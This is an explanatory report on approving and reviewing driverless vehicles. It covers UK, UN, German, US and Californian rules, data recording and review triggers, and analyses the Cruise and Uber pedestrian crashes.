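The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides permission into several decisions. The government may authorise a vehicle only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling or monitoring it, and the Act aims for such vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If no one on board can take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Passenger services can obtain a separate permit. When Chen and Hynd described the scheme for the transport research company TRL in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (2025), the government had not finished the detailed regulations and planned to have the full scheme working in the second half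 of 2027.

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. There are two texts because countries belong to different treaties. One is a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The other is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement, to which the United States belongs. Members of the 1998 agreement start their own process for adopting the text into national law, and give written notice if they find they can't (NHTSA, *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global*, 2026).

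In a formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object to the draft UN Regulation on automated driving. It will become Regulation 185 at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), had expected the new rules, including this one, to enter into force in about a month. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but called them a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

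### Crashes that the car cannot avoid

Germany's transport minister asked the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), among other things, how far people can decide in advance what a car should do when every available manoeuvre may hurt somebody. Kirchmair (2023) sets out the commission's answers in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. Protecting human life comes before protecting animals or property. The car must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Nobody may offset victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

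The Commission also held that a genuine choice between one life and another depends on the situation, so nobody can standardise it beforehand. It compared this with the case of a driver who kills one person to save several. The driver acts unlawfully, but a court looking back at the special circumstances may find that he was not culpable. The Commission thought such a judgement could not readily be turned into a general instruction written in advance. That warning applies equally to programmers and to reviewers who might want to turn their verdict on one crash into a rule for the fleet.

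The 2021 German Act on Autonomous Driving turned part of this into law. Section 1e requires an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable and the alternatives affect different interests, such as a person and a parked car, the system must give human life the highest priority. If every alternative endangers human life, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics. A 2022 decree added that the car must not prioritize protecting its occupants over protecting other road users and bystanders. Kirchmair calls this the "Mercedes rule" because it was a response to a Mercedes representative's statement that the company's cars would put their occupants first.

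Neither text settles whether a car that can't stop should swerve into one person to avoid hitting five. The Act has no rule for this case, and the Commission could not agree on a consistent explanation. It cited a constitutional court ruling on hijacked aircraft, under which sacrificing innocent people treats them as mere instruments. But it also considered what people would have reason to prefer before anyone knows who the victims will be. If six people are equally likely to end up in any of the six places, each has a five in six chance of dying if the car carries on and a one in six chance if it swerves, so all six have reason to prefer a car that swerves. This argument depends on the risks being equal, but on real streets they are not, and someone who usually walks alone would be worse off under a rule that favours groups.

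Kirchmair thinks the law should have gone further. In the Moral Machine experiment, which put such dilemmas to more than two million people online, most wanted the car to save the larger number. He accepts that a survey can't settle the matter, but argues that the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights does not rule out such programming, and that the question must be settled in law because companies have no right to decide it. TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with Commission member Christoph Lütge, is headlined "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". But if the law sets no rule on numbers, programmers still decide what the car does when it meets the five and the one.

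Hölzer argues from an engineering perspective that debates about idealised dilemmas lose touch with what cars can do, and that in a crash cars should brake by default rather than take evasive action. There are good physical reasons for this. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h removes 64 percent of the car's kinetic energy, and braking helps whether the object ahead is a child or a bin the software has mistaken for one. Swerving may endanger someone who was safe, and it uses tyre grip the car needs for braking. The default still needs exceptions, since steering into an empty lane is sometimes plainly better.

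The manufacturer also has to decide how likely harm to a person must be before the car damages property to avoid it, because the Act gives priority to human life without setting a threshold. Suppose a car can either scrape a parked van for certain or brake in its lane with a 1 percent chance of touching a pedestrian. Most people would choose to scrape the van, but they might not if the chance were one in ten million. The Act's ban on weighing people by personal characteristics is easier to check in advance. A car may need to tell children from adults because children run into the road more often. An inspector can verify that the car uses this classification only to predict movement, and never to decide how bad a collision would be. The manufacturer should document both the thresholds and the permitted uses of such classifications before the car drives, or the reviewer will have to infer them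 from a crash.

### When the car has time to ask

The table sorts driving decisions by the time available for making them.

| Time available | Example | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks or months | Whether the cars may use roads with trams | Engineers, managers and authorities |
| Hours | Whether to keep the fleet out of a district that may flood tonight | The operator's control room |
| Half a minute or more, at a standstill | Whether to cross a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry | A remote assistant |
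| A few seconds | Whether to pull into a gap in traffic | The system, under general rules |
| Less than a second | Whether to brake for a child | The system, under general rules |

A slow car can also request human input early. At 30 km/h, a car that detects roadworks 200 metres ahead has 24 seconds before it reaches them, and it can stop if nobody responds.

German law gives the remote role to a "technical supervisor", who must be a natural person. The supervisor doesn't steer. Remote driving, in which a distant person takes over the controls, comes under a separate ordinance of 2025. As the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages describe the requirements, an exchange about the broken-down lorry would go like this:

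1. The car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, so it stops in the safest place it can find and switches on its hazard lights. The law calls this the minimal-risk condition.
2. It alerts the supervisor, proposes possible manoeuvres and sends data for judging the situation.
3. The supervisor assesses the scene and approves a manoeuvre, or leaves the car where it is.
4. The car checks the approved manoeuvre. If it would endanger people, the car must not carry it out and remains in the minimal-risk condition.
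5. If the radio link fails or an intruder gains access to it, the car returns to the minimal-risk condition by itself.

The supervisor and the passengers can also deactivate the driving function at any time, and the car then brings itself to a stop. This is a prior human decision, but an unusual one because the car can block it.

A supervisor can still approve the wrong manoeuvre. If the picture the supervisor sees is five seconds old, a pedestrian may have walked about seven metres since it was taken. The picture may also leave out something important, such as a police officer's shout or a cyclist hidden behind a lorry. And because the car proposes the manoeuvres, a hurried supervisor may pick the best one on the list when the right choice is to wait.

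The car's own check catches some of these mistakes, but it is weakest where the car most needs help. If the car requested help because it could not tell whether a cable across the road was live, the check can't detect a wrong answer from the supervisor.

Supervisors are more likely to hurry their answers when their workload is heavy. Suppose one supervisor oversees 30 cars, each car sends a request every two hours, and each answer takes a minute. Answering them takes 15 minutes an hour. If a power cut then turns off the traffic lights and all 30 cars send requests at once, the last one waits half an hour unless the supervisor starts approving requests without studying them. Before the cars drive, the operator should therefore limit how many cars a supervisor may have, specify what the supervisor must see before answering, and require each car to stay where it is until it gets an answer.

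### What a reviewer needs from the record

Suppose a robotaxi hits a woman who has stepped out between two parked vans. A recording of the car's speed shows how hard it braked, but not why it braked late. The software may have failed to detect her, classified her as part of a van, predicted that she would wait, or chosen a plan that left too little room. Each of these faults needs a different correction, and a reviewer can tell which one occurred only if the car has recorded what its software detected, predicted and planned.

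The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for Data Collection for Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicles (ADS-DVs)* (2020), an industry document, recommends recording 39 items, 25 from older standards and 14 new, to show what the system "saw" and "did". The table lists the data that a full review of outcomes would need and compares it with the UN's Data Storage System for Automated Driving, which Chen and Hynd liken to an aircraft's black box.

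| Record | What a reviewer can find out | UN storage system |
|---|---|---|
| Who was in control | Whether the system, a person on board or a remote person was driving | Time-stamped changes of control |
| Sensor data | Whether the woman was visible, and from when | Camera images around a trigger |
| Detected objects | Whether the software found her and what it took her for | Subject of drafting proposals in 2026 |
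| Predictions | Whether it expected her to step out | Not in Chen and Hynd's outline |
| Chosen and rejected plans | Whether a safer plan was available, and why the software ranked it lower | Not in Chen and Hynd's outline |
| Software version | Which cars would act in the same way | Not in Chen and Hynd's outline |
| Remote messages | What the car asked, what the assistant saw and what the answer was | Not in Chen and Hynd's outline |

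The UN system logs time-stamped events throughout the drive, such as a switch to automated driving, an emergency manoeuvre or a serious fault. When triggered, for example by a collision, it also saves a detailed series of measurements. A correction to the draft summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) made camera images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. At 50 km/h the car covers 97 metres in seven seconds, so the images would usually include an unwise choice of speed shortly before a crash. They would not include a mistaken answer given remotely half a minute earlier.

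An ordinary event data recorder holds much less. Chen and Hynd note that it typically saves data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags, so it may record nothing when a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026), the UN regulation governing these recorders does not cover the vehicle's identity, its location, or the date and time. The recorder can show how a car moved in the last seconds before a severe crash, but a reviewer needs other evidence to identify the crash.

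German law requires more data about remote messages than either device records. Under section 1g of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper of an autonomous vehicle must store, among other things, its position, its software status, the times at which someone approved an alternative manoeuvre, and the commands it received from outside. The keeper must do this for accidents, near misses and interventions by the technical supervisor.

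Some newer systems use a single neural network to turn camera images into a path, and may have no list of detected objects or rejected plans to store. For these systems, the sensor data and the exact software version matter even more, because engineers can learn what the system would have done differently only by running it again.

### How long to keep it, and who may read it

A car's recorder has limited memory, so new data eventually overwrite old data. Level 3 cars in Germany store their position and the times at which control passed between driver and car. German rules require these data to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. The longer period suits injured people much better, since they may take months to recover before they make a claim, and in England they generally have three years to sue. A cyclist who complains about a near miss after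 seven months may find that the data have been deleted, so an operator should preserve them as soon as anyone reports an event, whether or not the car registered one.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises UN guidance that requires the data to be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard, whether the car or a remote server stores them. This prevents the manufacturer from being the only one with the equipment to read the data, but it does not give an injured person the right to read them. In the United States, a 2015 federal law makes the data in an event data recorder the property of the vehicle's owner or lessee. That protects private motorists, but the owner of a robotaxi is usually a company whose conduct is in question.

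The German Ethics Commission's approach to data has the same weakness. According to a summary by iMOVE Australia, a transport research centre, the Commission's rules require a record of who is driving but also let drivers decide whether others may share and use their vehicle data. If a robotaxi company had the same right as a driver, it could withhold evidence against itself.

Privacy is a serious reason to record less. A robotaxi films everyone it passes, and its location history shows where its passengers live, worship and see a doctor. *Vertrauenswürdige IT für autonome Kfz* (Kleemann and Arzt, 2023) considers consent, contract, legal provisions and legitimate interests as grounds for processing such data. Consent and contract can cover only passengers, so recording in the street has to rest on legal provisions or legitimate interests. It is easier to justify recording a few seconds around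 a dangerous event on those grounds than filming all day.

Storage cost is another reason to decide in advance what to record. If a car's sensors produce one gigabyte a second, the car will generate 36 terabytes in ten hours of driving, and a fleet of 3,000 cars will generate 108,000 terabytes a day. If each car saved only 14 seconds around each of 20 triggers a day, it would keep 280 gigabytes, less than 1 percent of its data. Chen and Hynd's project sorted possible data into "must haves" and "nice to haves" partly to limit this burden on manufacturers.

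If a vehicle records only around triggers, the choice of trigger determines which events it records. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), associations of vehicle makers and suppliers argue that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for heavy vehicles if they have to store the data for several months. They have a point, because a lorry brakes hard for many harmless reasons. But a collision trigger records no near misses, and even a braking trigger fails to record a car that passes a cyclist far too closely without slowing down.

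A workable compromise is to store different data for different periods. The car can keep small records, such as the software version, changes of control and remote messages, for years. It can keep full sensor data, encrypted, for a day or two, and longer only after a trigger, a complaint or a random selection. Someone other than the product team should hold the encryption key and log every use of it. Reviewers of ordinary samples can work with blurred faces and number plates, while an investigator of an injury gets the original images. The operator has to build all this before the first journey, because nobody can recover data that the car never stored.

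## Which events are reviewed, by whom, and how they are reported

A fleet of 3,000 cars records far more driving than its operator could pay people to watch. Operators and regulators therefore set triggers, which are conditions for sending an event to a reviewer. An event that meets none of these conditions normally goes unreviewed, even if it was fully recorded.

### Choosing the events

| Trigger | What reviewers see | What they don't see |
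|---|---|---|
| Injury | The most serious harm, often with police or hospital records | Dangerous driving that hurt nobody |
| Any contact | Bumps and scrapes that may reveal a fault before it injures someone | Harm without contact |
| Traffic violation | Rule-breaking that happened to do no harm | Dangerous driving within the law, and violations that nobody noticed |
| Near miss | Close calls, which are far more common than crashes | Hazards that the car's software never detected |
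| Complaint | Driving that frightened or obstructed other people | Events whose victims didn't know whom to tell |
| Random sample | Ordinary driving, including bad habits that nobody thought to look for | Nearly all rare faults |

When only injuries trigger a review, which mistakes get reviewed depends heavily on luck. A car that runs a red light at an empty junction has made the same mistake as one that runs the light and hits a cyclist, but only the second is reviewed.

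Reviewing every crash that involves contact can reveal a fault earlier than reviewing only crashes that cause injury. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes 16 crashes in Texas, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Only one caused an injury, and it was minor. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, noticed that Avride's cars were changing lanes into other vehicles and failing to slow for stopped ones. It opened an investigation in May 2026, and in August Avride recalled 223 vehicles to correct the software. A reviewer who saw only crashes with injuries would have had one case, too few to show a pattern.

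Some serious harm involves no contact. Popa (2026), in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, reports that driverless cars had been driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. A patient could die from the delay without being counted in crash statistics. Illegally passing a stopped school bus is just as easy to overlook because it usually doesn't cause a collision. According to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), reports of Waymo robotaxis doing this continued after a software fix, and nearly 2,900 of the cars are now under federal scrutiny. A violation trigger catches such cases if a camera, a police officer or the car's own software detects them.

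Engineers often identify near misses by time to collision, the time until two road users would meet if both kept their course and speed. A car travelling at 36 km/h, 15 metres behind a stationary van, has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. Software flags events that fall below a chosen threshold, so the threshold determines the reviewers' workload. If 3,000 cars each drive 200 km a day and the software flags one event every 500 km, reviewers receive 1,200 events a day. At five minutes each, these take 100 hours to review. A lower threshold reduces the workload but excludes some real close calls.

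This trigger may also leave the worst near misses off the list, because the software can't calculate how close the car came to a pedestrian it never detected. The operator can find some of them by running a second, slower detection program on the stored sensor data. Complaints also help if the pedestrian can identify the car and knows whom to contact. A large fleet number on the door and a telephone line that anyone can use would cost an operator very little.

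### What a clean random sample proves

If reviewers draw 3,000 junction crossings at random and find no failures, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/3,000, or 1 crossing in 1,000. This calculation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because reviewers need about 3/*p* random draws for a 95 percent chance of finding a fault that occurs at rate *p*.

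Even a low failure rate can mean many failures across a large fleet. If each of 3,000 cars crosses 200 junctions a day, the fleet makes 600,000 crossings, and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 600 failures every day. The sample doesn't show that this many occur, but it can't rule them out.

Reviewers can learn even less about fatal errors from a sample of 3,000 crossings. A mistake that the cars make once in ten million crossings would occur about every 17 days across the fleet, but almost never in the sample. Roughly one person dies in US traffic per 80 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is lower. It makes more sense to count every death than to sample.

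The bound of 1 in 1,000 also depends on some generous assumptions:

- Reviewers recognise every failure they see. If they miss half, the bound doubles to 1 in 500.
- The software stays the same. If the 3,000 crossings are spread equally over three versions, reviewers have 1,000 for each, and the bound for any one version is about 1 in 333.
- The draw is truly random. If the cars upload only part of their driving, the result applies only to that part.

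Operators can learn more from the same amount of review by sampling risky situations more heavily. If a stopped school bus appears in one crossing in 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 crossings will probably contain none. Reviewing 3,000 encounters with stopped school buses would give a bound of 1 in 1,000 for that situation.

Random samples are still useful because they test the other triggers. If reviewers found two dangerous crossings among the 3,000, and no trigger had flagged either, that would suggest roughly 400 unflagged cases a day across the fleet. An estimate based on two cases is very uncertain, but it is reason enough to investigate what the triggers are missing.

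### What companies must report to the US regulator

Crashes trigger federal reporting. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has been in force since 16 June 2025 and applies to the manufacturers and operators it names. They must report a crash on a public road if the automated driving system (ADS) was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

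| Report | Crashes covered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Five-day | Someone died or went to hospital; a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user; an airbag deployed; or a vehicle needed towing | Five calendar days after the company has notice |
| Monthly | Other crashes with expected property damage above $1,000, or with less damage if the automated car was the only vehicle or struck another vehicle or an object | 15th of the following month |
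| Update | Crashes already in a five-day report, if important new information emerges | 15th of the month after the company receives it |

Several rules make the order harder to evade. Under the 30-second rule, a company can't avoid reporting a crash because its system handed control to a person just before impact. A crash counts even if the automated car touched nothing, as long as someone alleges that its driving contributed. A company has notice as soon as it learns of an allegation, including from a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't checked the facts. Companies that report late, incompletely or untruthfully face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

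NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative of the crash. The agency still sees these items, but withholding them is a serious loss for outsiders, who then can't tell from the published report whether the car was somewhere it should not have been, or get a full account of what it did.

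In May 2026, NHTSA considered 14 comments on the order and decided to leave it unchanged. Most of the comments, including Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, supported an extension. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains the decision and mentions a plan to turn the order into a regulation. The agency expects about 5,425 reportable ADS crashes a year, of which 2,810 would need a five-day report.

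NHTSA refused to add near misses because reporting them would increase the burden on companies. It also defended leaving out minor crashes, saying that the damage threshold filters out many cases in which another vehicle hit a stationary robotaxi. Excluding these cases is sensible when the robotaxi was waiting at a red light, but less so when it had stopped for no reason in a fast lane. NHTSA acknowledged that automation can contribute to a crash even when the car is stationary, and it relies on complaints and news reports to find such cases.

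Some commenters wanted independent verification of the reports. NHTSA replied that this would delay information it needs while the evidence is fresh, and that it already compares reports with police records, news stories and complaints. Avoiding delay is a good reason not to verify the first report before it is filed, but it doesn't apply to later checks. If NHTSA compared a random 5 percent of reports with the cars' raw data a month later, it would examine about 270 cases a year, and companies wouldn't know in advance which reports would be checked.

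The figures also can't be used to rank companies. NHTSA doesn't collect total mileage under the order, so a company with many crashes may just have driven more than others. NHTSA also acknowledges on its crash-data page that in some older reports, companies labelled Level 2 driver assistance as an ADS or vice versa.

### California's notices of noncompliance

California collects information about conduct that the federal order leaves out. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the state's new rules on 28 April 2026, the day they were adopted. A background paper from the California State Assembly (2026) calls them the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018.

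A traffic ticket normally goes to a driver, and a driverless car has none. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when they see an alleged traffic violation. According to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the procedure works like this:

1. The officer may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming.
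2. The officer leaves it in the car with the registration papers, hands it to a company representative at the scene, or, if there was no traffic stop, provides it to the manufacturer at its listed address.
3. The manufacturer must forward it to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours of receiving it.
4. If the officer marks the case for priority review because the driving appeared to endanger others, the manufacturer has 24 hours.

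The DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a manufacturer that misses the deadline. It can also ask for information on its own initiative. The law firm Covington (2026) reports that "Preliminary Information Notices" can cover traffic violations, unpermitted operations and risky behaviour, and that the rules also increase regular data reporting.

This lets people outside the company start a review without waiting for a crash. But an officer has to be present, and the DMV receives the complaint through the manufacturer it concerns. If the police also sent a copy directly to the DMV, it would not have to rely on the manufacturer to pass the complaint on. California's additional rules may also meet federal resistance, because NHTSA wants federal requirements to replace what it calls an onerous patchwork of state laws.

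### Who reviews the event

A good trigger for review achieves little if the reviewer can't obtain the evidence or has a reason to ignore it. The main candidates for reviewer differ considerably in what evidence they can see and what action they can take.

| Reviewer | Independence | Access | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Low: it judges its own product | Complete and immediate | Can stop or change the fleet |
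| NHTSA | Independent of the company, but depends on its reports | Reports first, further data on demand | Investigations, penalties and recalls |
| US accident investigators (NTSB) | High: they write no vehicle rules | Wide, with help from the company | Recommendations only |
| UK inspectors | High by design | Statutory powers to obtain evidence | Findings and recommendations, without blame |
| Police | High | The scene and its witnesses; data often through the company | Criminal investigation |
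| Courts | High | Documents and sworn testimony | Binding judgments, usually years later |

The company has to be the first reviewer, since nobody else can understand the data within hours and take the cars off the road. It also has the most to lose from a bad finding, so its review can't be the only one after a serious event.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gains access to technical data and expertise by inviting the organisations involved, such as the carmaker and the operator, to join an investigation as parties. Their engineers help collect the facts, because often nobody else can interpret the system's data. The parties may propose conclusions, but the Board's staff write the analysis and the Board decides the probable cause. The Board does not allow lawyers or claimants' representatives to take part. In 2018, it removed Tesla as a party for releasing information about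 a fatal crash during the investigation.

The arrangement gives investigators expertise they could not hire, but it gives the company an early view of the evidence and some influence over which facts investigators look for. The injured person has no comparable role in the investigation. The Board also investigates only a small share of road crashes, so it will not review most robotaxi incidents.

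The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, not to establish blame or liability. Britain already investigates air, rail and marine accidents this way. Engineers are more likely to admit a mistake to someone who isn't preparing a case against them. For the same reason, someone other than the inspectors has to decide who should pay the victim.

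Police officers are usually the first outside reviewers to arrive. They can photograph the road and talk to witnesses before they leave, but they are trained to examine a driver's conduct, and the record of the car's decisions is on a server. Courts can force a company to hand over internal messages and make its staff answer questions under oath. But they hear only the cases that somebody brings, and a settlement may keep the evidence out of public view.

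After a serious event, the company should review the case immediately, and an outside body should review it separately, using the original data rather than the company's summary. The Cruise case shows how important it is for the outside body to have the original data.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the engineer Philip Koopman (2024) reconstructed its most serious crash from two investigation reports that the company had commissioned. On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both drove towards a crossing on the far side of the junction. A woman stepped onto the crossing against the pedestrian signal. She passed in front of the Cruise car and then stopped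 in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car struck her 2.9 seconds after the first impact, at about 30 km/h, and a front wheel ran over her. The car stopped with her underneath.

The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and did not recognise that a person was under the car, so the car began to pull over. It dragged her about six metres at up to 12 km/h and stopped only because her body made a wheel slip, which the system treated as a fault. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 30 metres. Remote assistance staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving again.

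Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's response team wrongly classed it as a minor collision and took two hours to raise it to the highest level. At 3:45 the next morning, someone at Cruise wrote clearly in an internal message that the car had moved forward with the woman underneath.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel later investigated for the company, and Cruise (2024) filed its report with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides. The firm found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before they met officials on 3 October. They had decided to play the video and let it "speak for itself", expecting officials to ask questions. What people learned therefore varied a great deal:

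| Audience | What Cruise provided | Was the dragging clear? |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, meeting on 3 October | A spoken summary, and a video whose dragging sequence did not play | No |
| NHTSA, later that day | The full video and a written report | In the video, but not in the report |
| California DMV, 3 October | A video over a poor connection; investigators could not establish which version | No, according to the DMV |
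| San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments, 3 October | The full video, with a discussion | Yes |
| Journalists | A video that ended around the moment of impact | No |
| NHTSA, 11 October | A second written report | No |

Cruise's staff cited the copy that NHTSA received as proof that they had meant to disclose everything. That copy counts in their favour, but the company's written account left out what its staff regarded as their biggest issue. Koopman notes that a paralegal drafted the first report with little supervision, while the deputy general counsel and the communications director both approved a draft narrative that did not mention the dragging. The company was preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed its car for the first impact.

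The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The fleet had kept running for 22 days after the crash because the chief executive regarded it as extremely rare. Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*, reports that Cruise then halted driverless operations nationwide. In early November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and finally described the dragging in a report to NHTSA. Koopman dates that report to 2 November, but the regulator dates it to 3 November.

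Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty. It had reviewed its older reports and added missing details to four, all about low-speed crashes without severe injury. It also agreed to report every 90 days on its software updates and its cars' known traffic violations, including unticketed ones. In November, Cruise admitted providing a false record to influence a federal investigation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* sets out the terms: a $500,000 fine, a safety compliance programme and three years in which prosecutors could revive the charge if the company broke the agreement. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise also faced a possible $1.5 million fine in a separate state case and had offered to pay $75,000.

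These sums were small for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing its permit hurt Cruise far more. The chief executive resigned, other staff who had briefed regulators left, and the company cut about a quarter of its workforce. Koopman argues that the failure to disclose, more than the crash, was the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations. Luu, who summarised the Quinn Emanuel report on a blog, thinks Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies would have been. If so, regulators can't count on companies to volunteer bad news and need to ask specific questions, such as whether the car moved again after it first stopped.

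The crash met the reporting threshold, and Cruise filed both early reports on time. But a reviewer who relied on the written reports would have examined why the car hit a woman whom another driver had thrown in front of it, and would have missed the fault that led the car to drag her.

### Signs of an incomplete report

The Cruise case and the federal reporting rules suggest some warning signs. Each justifies a request for the original data, though none proves that a company is hiding something.

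- **The story ends too early.** The narrative or video stops at the first impact, not when every vehicle has come to its final rest and the injured person is free.
- **The injuries don't fit.** Long abrasions, for instance, are hard to explain by a single blow from a bumper.
- **Different audiences received different versions.** Reviewers should ask who else has seen a video, and compare its length with theirs.
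- **Other people's mistakes take up most of the account.** Cruise's early statements said much about the Nissan and little about its own car.
- **The wording settles a disputed question.** In a blog post, Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck" the woman. Koopman cites the company's own technical investigators, who found that it could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane.
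- **Statements about who knew cover only employees.** Cruise's remote assistance staff were contractors, so they could have seen the dragging at once without any "employee" knowing.
- **Important fields say "unknown".** NHTSA expects detailed reports on ADS crashes because the cars have so many sensors, so the company should explain why it lacks an answer.
- **The severity rises in later versions.** The agency expects companies to update only about 4 percent of their five-day ADS reports, which makes a series of corrections from one company worth a closer look.
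- **Outside records disagree.** Emergency calls, fire service logs and hospital records come from people who have no stake in the car's reputation.

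## Reconstructing an event and judging the vehicle's conduct

A reviewer has to establish what the car did and then judge whether that was good enough. It helps to separate these tasks, because people who agree on every detail of a crash may still reach different verdicts if they compare the car with different drivers.

### The steps of an investigation

In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, Arnold and Perren (2022) proposed an investigation procedure to the UK government on behalf of TRL. They modelled it on Britain's air, marine and rail accident investigations, which they simplified to four stages. Somebody reports the incident (report), an investigating body decides whether to look further (respond), a team investigates (react), and the industry changes its practice (refine).

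Up to three investigations may run at the same time. The police look for offences by people, such as the driver of another car. A regulator asks whether the vehicle met the safety claims behind its approval, although Arnold and Perren expect the manufacturer to do most of the investigation into causes. An independent body looks for lessons without assigning blame. Arnold and Perren recommend that this body at first investigate every collision involving a vehicle at Level 3 or above, and later focus more on patterns across many events.

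Investigators start by securing the evidence, since much of it soon disappears. A shop's security camera may overwrite its footage within days, and a software update changes how the car would behave in a rerun. Investigators copy the original data, along with the exact software version, the map and any remote messages. They also compute a digital fingerprint of each file, which will no longer match if anyone alters the file. Arnold and Perren point out that success will depend on whether investigators can obtain and interpret data from commercially sensitive technology. Investigators will still need traditional skills, such as checking a car for mechanical defects.

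Investigators next align the clocks, because each device keeps its own time. At 72 km/h a car covers 20 metres a second, so a camera clock that is 0.3 seconds behind puts the car six metres from where it was. Investigators look for an event that several devices recorded, usually the impact, which appears as a jolt in the motion data and as a particular frame in the video. They can correct a constant offset with one shared event. If a clock also runs fast or slow, they need another shared event some time before or after.

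Investigators can then build a timeline. It should list the physical facts, such as where the pedestrian was, separately from how the software classified her, where it predicted she would go and what it planned to do. Investigators who mix the two may mistake the software's failure to detect her for evidence that nobody was in the road.

Using the timeline, investigators work backwards from the harm until they reach a point at which the car could have avoided it. If the car can only brake, and is travelling at speed *v* with distance *d* left, it must slow at *v*²/(2*d*) or more to stop in time. Once that figure exceeds what the tyres can deliver, braking can only reduce the impact speed. Investigators can always find an earlier choice to examine, back to the choice to drive at all, so they need a rule for where to stop. A workable rule is to look for the earliest moment when information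 that the car or its makers already had gave a reason to act differently. This rule is hard to apply fairly because people who know the outcome tend to find the early warnings obvious.

The last step is to identify each fault separately. To find faults in the software, investigators can give each part the correct input and see what it does. If the planner brakes in time when it receives a correct prediction, the fault lies in prediction or perception. Organisational faults concern what people chose to build, test and supervise, so finding them requires different evidence, such as training records, internal messages and interviews.

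### The Uber crash in Tempe

The crash that the NTSB investigated in Tempe, Arizona, suits this method well because the car recorded so much. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental ADS hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at a point with no crossing. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene if necessary.

The table follows the Board's timeline. The last column, calculated from the recorded speeds and distances, gives the steady braking needed to stop the car before it reached her.

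| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go | Braking needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | No prediction | 1.8 |
| 5.2 | 72 | Unknown object | Nowhere | 2.0 |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Nowhere | 2.5 |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 2.7 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane | About 3 to 4 |
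| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | 70 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | 6.8 |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | 8.4 |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | 46 |

For the first few seconds, moderate braking would have been enough. Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 m/s², so by 1.2 seconds before impact the car could no longer stop in time. The police estimated that the car could have braked at about 9 m/s² on that road, so even this late, it was partly a limit chosen by engineers that kept the car from stopping in time.

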